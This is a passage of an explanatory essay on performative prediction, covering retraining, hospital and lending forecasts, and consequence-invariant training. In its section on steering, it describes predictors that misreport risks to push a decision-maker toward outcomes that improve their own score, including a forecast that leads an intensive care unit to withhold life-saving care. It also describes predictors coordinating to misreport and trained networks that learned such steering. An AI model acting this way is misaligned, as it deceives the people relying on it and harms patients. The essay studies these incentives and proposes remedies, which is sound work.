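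Lee and Zrnic also bound the total extra risk over $T$ rounds, compared with having the stable predictor in place each time. They call this total the stability regret:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathrm{PR}_t(\theta_t)-\mathrm{PR}_t(\theta_t^{PS})\big)\le\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\Big(\|\theta_1-\theta_1^{PS}\|+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|\theta_{t+1}^{PS}-\theta_t^{PS}\|\Big).$$

$L$ limits how quickly performative risk changes with the parameters. The bracket is the sum of the starting distance from the stable predictor and the total distance that the stable predictor moves. Retraining therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly, but the bound guarantees little if they jump every round. In simulations based on credit records, a larger outside share of the data reduced regret when the outside data stayed fixed and increased it when they changed at random.

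The hospital's threshold violates the condition, because moving the score from 30% to 31% changes the return rate by 25 percentage points. A forecast can still be stable if the score doesn't affect how most patients are treated. If 80% of these patients are on wards that ignore the score and never give the treatment, a score of 35% leads to an overall return rate of 35%. But this forecast is wrong for every patient, since each one's risk is either 15% with the treatment or 40% without it.

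### Three possible targets

The difficulty comes partly from using one number to describe patients who may or may not get treatment. The hospital could choose among three targets.

| Target | Value in the example | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the forecast | 40% | Patients whose scores stayed hidden |
| Risk given each treatment | 40% untreated, 15% treated | Comparable patients with and without the treatment |
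| Risk as it turns out | No accurate value | Patients whose doctors saw the score, or both rates above and a known treatment rule |

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) explains that warning systems can be interpreted as predicting the risk patients would face if no forecast were shown. The outcomes for this target come from cases where the forecast was withheld. This risk can differ from the untreated risk. If doctors would treat a fifth of these patients on their own judgement, the risk without the forecast would be 35%.

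*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) recommends predicting what would happen under a specified decision, and argues that under reasonable conditions this makes retraining unnecessary. The hospital would publish both 40% and 15%, and both would remain accurate whatever the doctors decided. Treatment is a context variable. Deploying the score changed how many patients get the treatment but not what the treatment does, so the relation stays the same once treatment is included as an input.

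The score influenced the treated patients' outcomes by leading to their treatment. Those outcomes can still show the risk under treatment if the score affects patients only through a treatment that the hospital records, and if the treated and untreated patients are comparable. If doctors withhold the treatment from frail patients and the records don't mention frailty, the treatment will look better than it is. The hospital could avoid both problems by hiding some patients' scores and assigning their treatment at random. The score could not then influence their outcomes, but some of them would miss a treatment that helps them.

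Recording the decision doesn't remove every kind of feedback. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bank that charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. Forecasting the risk at each interest rate could solve that problem, but the forecasts would not account for any customers who change their payment habits to get a better score.

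### When the treatment's effect drifts

Now suppose the treatment becomes less effective, so that 25% of treated patients return instead of 15%. The hospital can't detect this from the hidden scores, because untreated patients still return 40% of the time. It needs outcomes from treated patients, and about 75 would be enough for the 10-point change to equal two standard errors.

Outcomes from treated patients alone would not explain the increase. The treatment may still cut the risk by the same proportion, but if patients have become sicker and their untreated risk has risen to 67%, the treated rate would also be 25%. Hidden scores distinguish the two cases, because untreated patients would return 67% of the time if patients had become sicker and 40% of the time if they had not.

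Lee and Zrnic's model does not cover a treatment whose effect changes over time, because $D(\theta)$ stays the same from round to round. They note that their measures of regret also apply when the response itself changes, but they assume the mixture above to prove their bounds.

Influenced outcomes are hardest to avoid when nobody controls or records how people respond to forecasts. The fuel forecaster can learn from hidden forecasts that 10% of towns run out of fuel when no forecast is published, but not how drivers react to a published one. If it publishes a forecast of 10% in some randomly chosen towns and 30% in others, shortages occur in 16% of the first group and 28% of the second, which shows how strongly drivers respond. The forecaster has to repeat the experiment if drivers later become more cautious or more sceptical. Because the forecasts influenced these outcomes, the developer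 can use them to estimate the response without rewarding the predictor for causing it.

### Forecasts that steer the decision

When a predictor publishes a forecast for each treatment, the hospital can score only the forecast for the treatment it chooses, because it sees no other outcome. This creates a new incentive for the predictor to steer the hospital toward the treatment whose outcome is easier to predict, since doing so could improve its expected score.

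*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit whose patients have a 90% risk of death, which extra care would cut to 20%. If the predictor reports both risks honestly, the unit gives extra care and the expected Brier score is 0.16. If it instead forecasts a 95% risk with extra care, the unit withholds that care. The hospital then scores only the correct 90% forecast, and the expected score improves to 0.09, since lower Brier scores are better. Othman and Sandholm had earlier shown that, with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision-maker always takes the action they prefer.

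Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each one relative to the others. An easier outcome then improves every predictor's score equally, so a predictor gains no advantage by steering the decision. The unit also has to act on the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose two predictors both report a 95% risk with extra care. If one switches to the accurate figure of 20%, the unit gives the care, and that predictor's expected Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.72 for the other. Each predictor can therefore improve its relative score by correcting the other's false forecast.

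Hudson proves that with this arrangement the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning any situation where no predictor could gain by changing only its own report. Only this kind of zero-sum scoring guarantees this. The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Predictors could also coordinate to misreport without losing anything.

Hudson also trained neural networks on an artificial problem with eight possible actions and deliberately rewarded them for influencing the choice. Ordinary training made forecasts for the chosen action more accurate, but it eventually made forecasts across all the actions less accurate, and the user's results stopped improving. Zero-sum training improved both kinds of accuracy and could also remove much of the steering from networks that had already learned it. These results are encouraging evidence that the method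 works in training, but they come from a toy problem. The method also doesn't supply the missing outcomes for treatments that the hospital never tries.

### Retraining and seeking the optimum

A developer can use influenced outcomes in two quite different ways. The difference is visible in the slope of the performative risk for a single forecast $p$ that makes the chance of the event $f(p)$:

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{PR}}{dp}=2\big(p-f(p)\big)+(1-2p)\,f'(p).$$

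The first term measures how far the forecast is from the outcome rate. The second measures how changing that rate affects the score. Ordinary retraining treats the data as fixed, so it reduces the first term to zero and ignores the second. A method that seeks the performative optimum uses both, so it rewards the predictor for influence that improves its score.

In the fuel example, the first term is zero at 25%, and retraining stops there. The second term is 0.3, so a lower forecast would score better. A developer who doesn't know how drivers respond can discover this by varying the forecast. Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that deploys two slightly different predictors and moves toward the one with the better score. If half the towns see 20% and half see 30%, the expected Brier scores are 0.172 and 0.202, so the method lowers the forecast. Miller and colleagues instead estimate the response,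 then calculate the best predictor from that estimate, which can take much less data.

Finding the optimum is harder than retraining. Small adjustments are guaranteed to reach it only if the performative risk is convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere. In the fuel example, the risk is convex only if a one-point rise in the forecast changes the shortage rate by less than half a point, while retraining settles as long as the change is less than one point. The actual change is 0.6 points, so retraining settles, but the risk is not convex. It would become convex if more than a sixth of towns were unaffected by the forecast.

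A forecast with a better score may also lead to worse outcomes for patients. In the readmission example, the best score comes from a forecast just above 30%, and patients get the treatment. Now suppose the intensive care unit uses a single forecast for all its patients and gives extra care only if the predicted risk of death is above 70%. The forecast with the best Brier score is exactly 70%, so the unit withholds extra care and 90% of the patients die. That forecast scores 0.13. A forecast of 90% would have led the unit to give extra care, which would have saved most of them, but it scores 0.65.

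### Why self-fulfilling forecasts survive

Ordinary retraining can favour self-fulfilling forecasts, even though it doesn't reward a predictor for making its forecasts come true. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast a readmission score, which prompts care that prevents the predicted outcome, with a mortality score, which can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Retraining changes the readmission score because it looks wrong afterwards, but leaves the mortality score in place because it looks right.

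van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. For slow-growing tumours the figures are 65% and 60%. The centre has always treated everyone, so its survival score gives 40% and 65%. It now offers radiotherapy only to patients whose score is above 50%, and survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%.

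Retraining lowers their score to 20%, which is accurate, and the centre continues to withhold the treatment that would help them most. This group's Brier score is now 0.16, better than the 0.24 when everyone got radiotherapy. The retrained score also separates the two groups more clearly than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that harmful deployments could raise AUC, the measure of how well a score ranks patients, by more than 0.1. A rise in AUC can also accompany a benefit, as the same rise would have here if the centre had treated nobody before.

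Choosing between versions by accuracy also favours such forecasts. A version that overstated survival at 55% would lead the centre to treat patients with fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them would survive. Its Brier score would be 0.26, so a manager who chose by accuracy would prefer the version that predicts 20%. Hudson lists other ways a predictor could come to favour forecasts that influence the outcome, without anyone designing it to. For example, the model might search for forecasts with good expected scores, or a strategy it learned on historical data might carry over to a setting where its forecasts affect the result.

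### Consequence-invariant training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule than leaving the second term out of the slope. The rule, called consequence-invariant training, develops the earlier idea of training on a static dataset. The training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions must not reward or rank the predictor according to the real or predicted consequences of deploying its answers. A developer can still train the predictor to forecast what its answers would cause.

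They also give a mathematical version of the requirement. If future events are relabelled without changing the past or any prior probabilities, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. Training therefore can't favour one future over another with the same prior probability. Their example is a point that moves left or right at random, with forecasts influencing the direction. An invariant predictor can't steer the point toward a target on the right from every position, because it would have to exert an equal pull toward the mirror-image target on the left. It could still steer the point toward the centre, which is its own mirror image.

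During a training run, the dataset is fixed and excludes whatever that run's predictor causes after deployment. This only delays the use of those consequences, since they may enter a larger dataset for a later run as ordinary observations. If the later records include the published score and the treatment, the predictor can learn that the treatment reduced readmissions from 40% to 15%. If they include only the patient's condition and the outcome, it may learn only that such patients return 15% of the time, as in ordinary retraining.

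Bengio and colleagues answer the objection about performative prediction by treating a published forecast as an action. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system published a given number $q$, and separate software looks for a number that satisfies

$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ \text{publish } q\big),$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate. If several numbers qualify, the software chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. If none qualifies, it can publish the number that comes closest.

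In the readmission example, no score matches the readmission rate that results from it. A score of 30% comes closest, missing the resulting rate of 40% by 10 points, while any higher score misses by at least 15. But at 30%, nobody gets the treatment. The proposed safety check blocks an answer if it would make a specified harm sufficiently more likely than giving no answer. It would allow a score of 30%, because patients without a score also go untreated. The hospital would do better to publish the risk with and without treatment, or to write a rule that accounts for the benefit of treatment.

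The proposal also assumes that the causal mechanisms behind future events already operated in the past. If a treatment loses its effect, the cause must be a stable mechanism, such as growing resistance. The predictor may still need a later dataset to learn how common resistance has become. Bengio and colleagues have not built such a system, and they acknowledge that it would be hard to tell from a predictor's answers whether it meets the mathematical requirement.

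### Outcomes that never appear

Sometimes the decision determines whether anyone sees an outcome, as with the rejected applicants missing from the earlier loan records. This is the selective labels problem, and hiding the score doesn't solve it, because rejected applicants have no loan to repay.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining can go wrong in this situation. In its example, every applicant would repay. A tenth of the applicants belong to one group and the rest to another, and the model can't score the larger group higher than the smaller one. If the model were trained on everyone's outcomes, the best it could do would be to give everyone the same score. But suppose it starts by scoring the smaller group slightly higher, and the lender approves only that group. All the approved applicants repay, so retraining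 on their outcomes pushes the two scores as far apart as the model allows. The larger group ends up with the lowest possible score, even though the forecasts had no effect on anyone's ability to repay.

As a partial remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues assume a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and train the model against a near-worst case within that range. The possible error in each update shrinks as the ranges narrow and as the lender approves more applicants. In a simulated lending market, this method gave results close to those of training with every outcome known. They can use earlier approvals to narrow the ranges if the chance of repayment changes only slightly when the model changes. A recession could break that assumption by changing repayment for reasons unrelated to the model.

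The lender could also approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. To estimate a default rate near 30% with a standard error of 5 points, it would need 84 such loans, about 25 of which would default. If it approved 2% of rejected applicants, it would need 4,200 rejected applicants to make 84 loans. The score could not have influenced whether these borrowers defaulted, provided that it didn't affect the interest rate or other terms of their loans.
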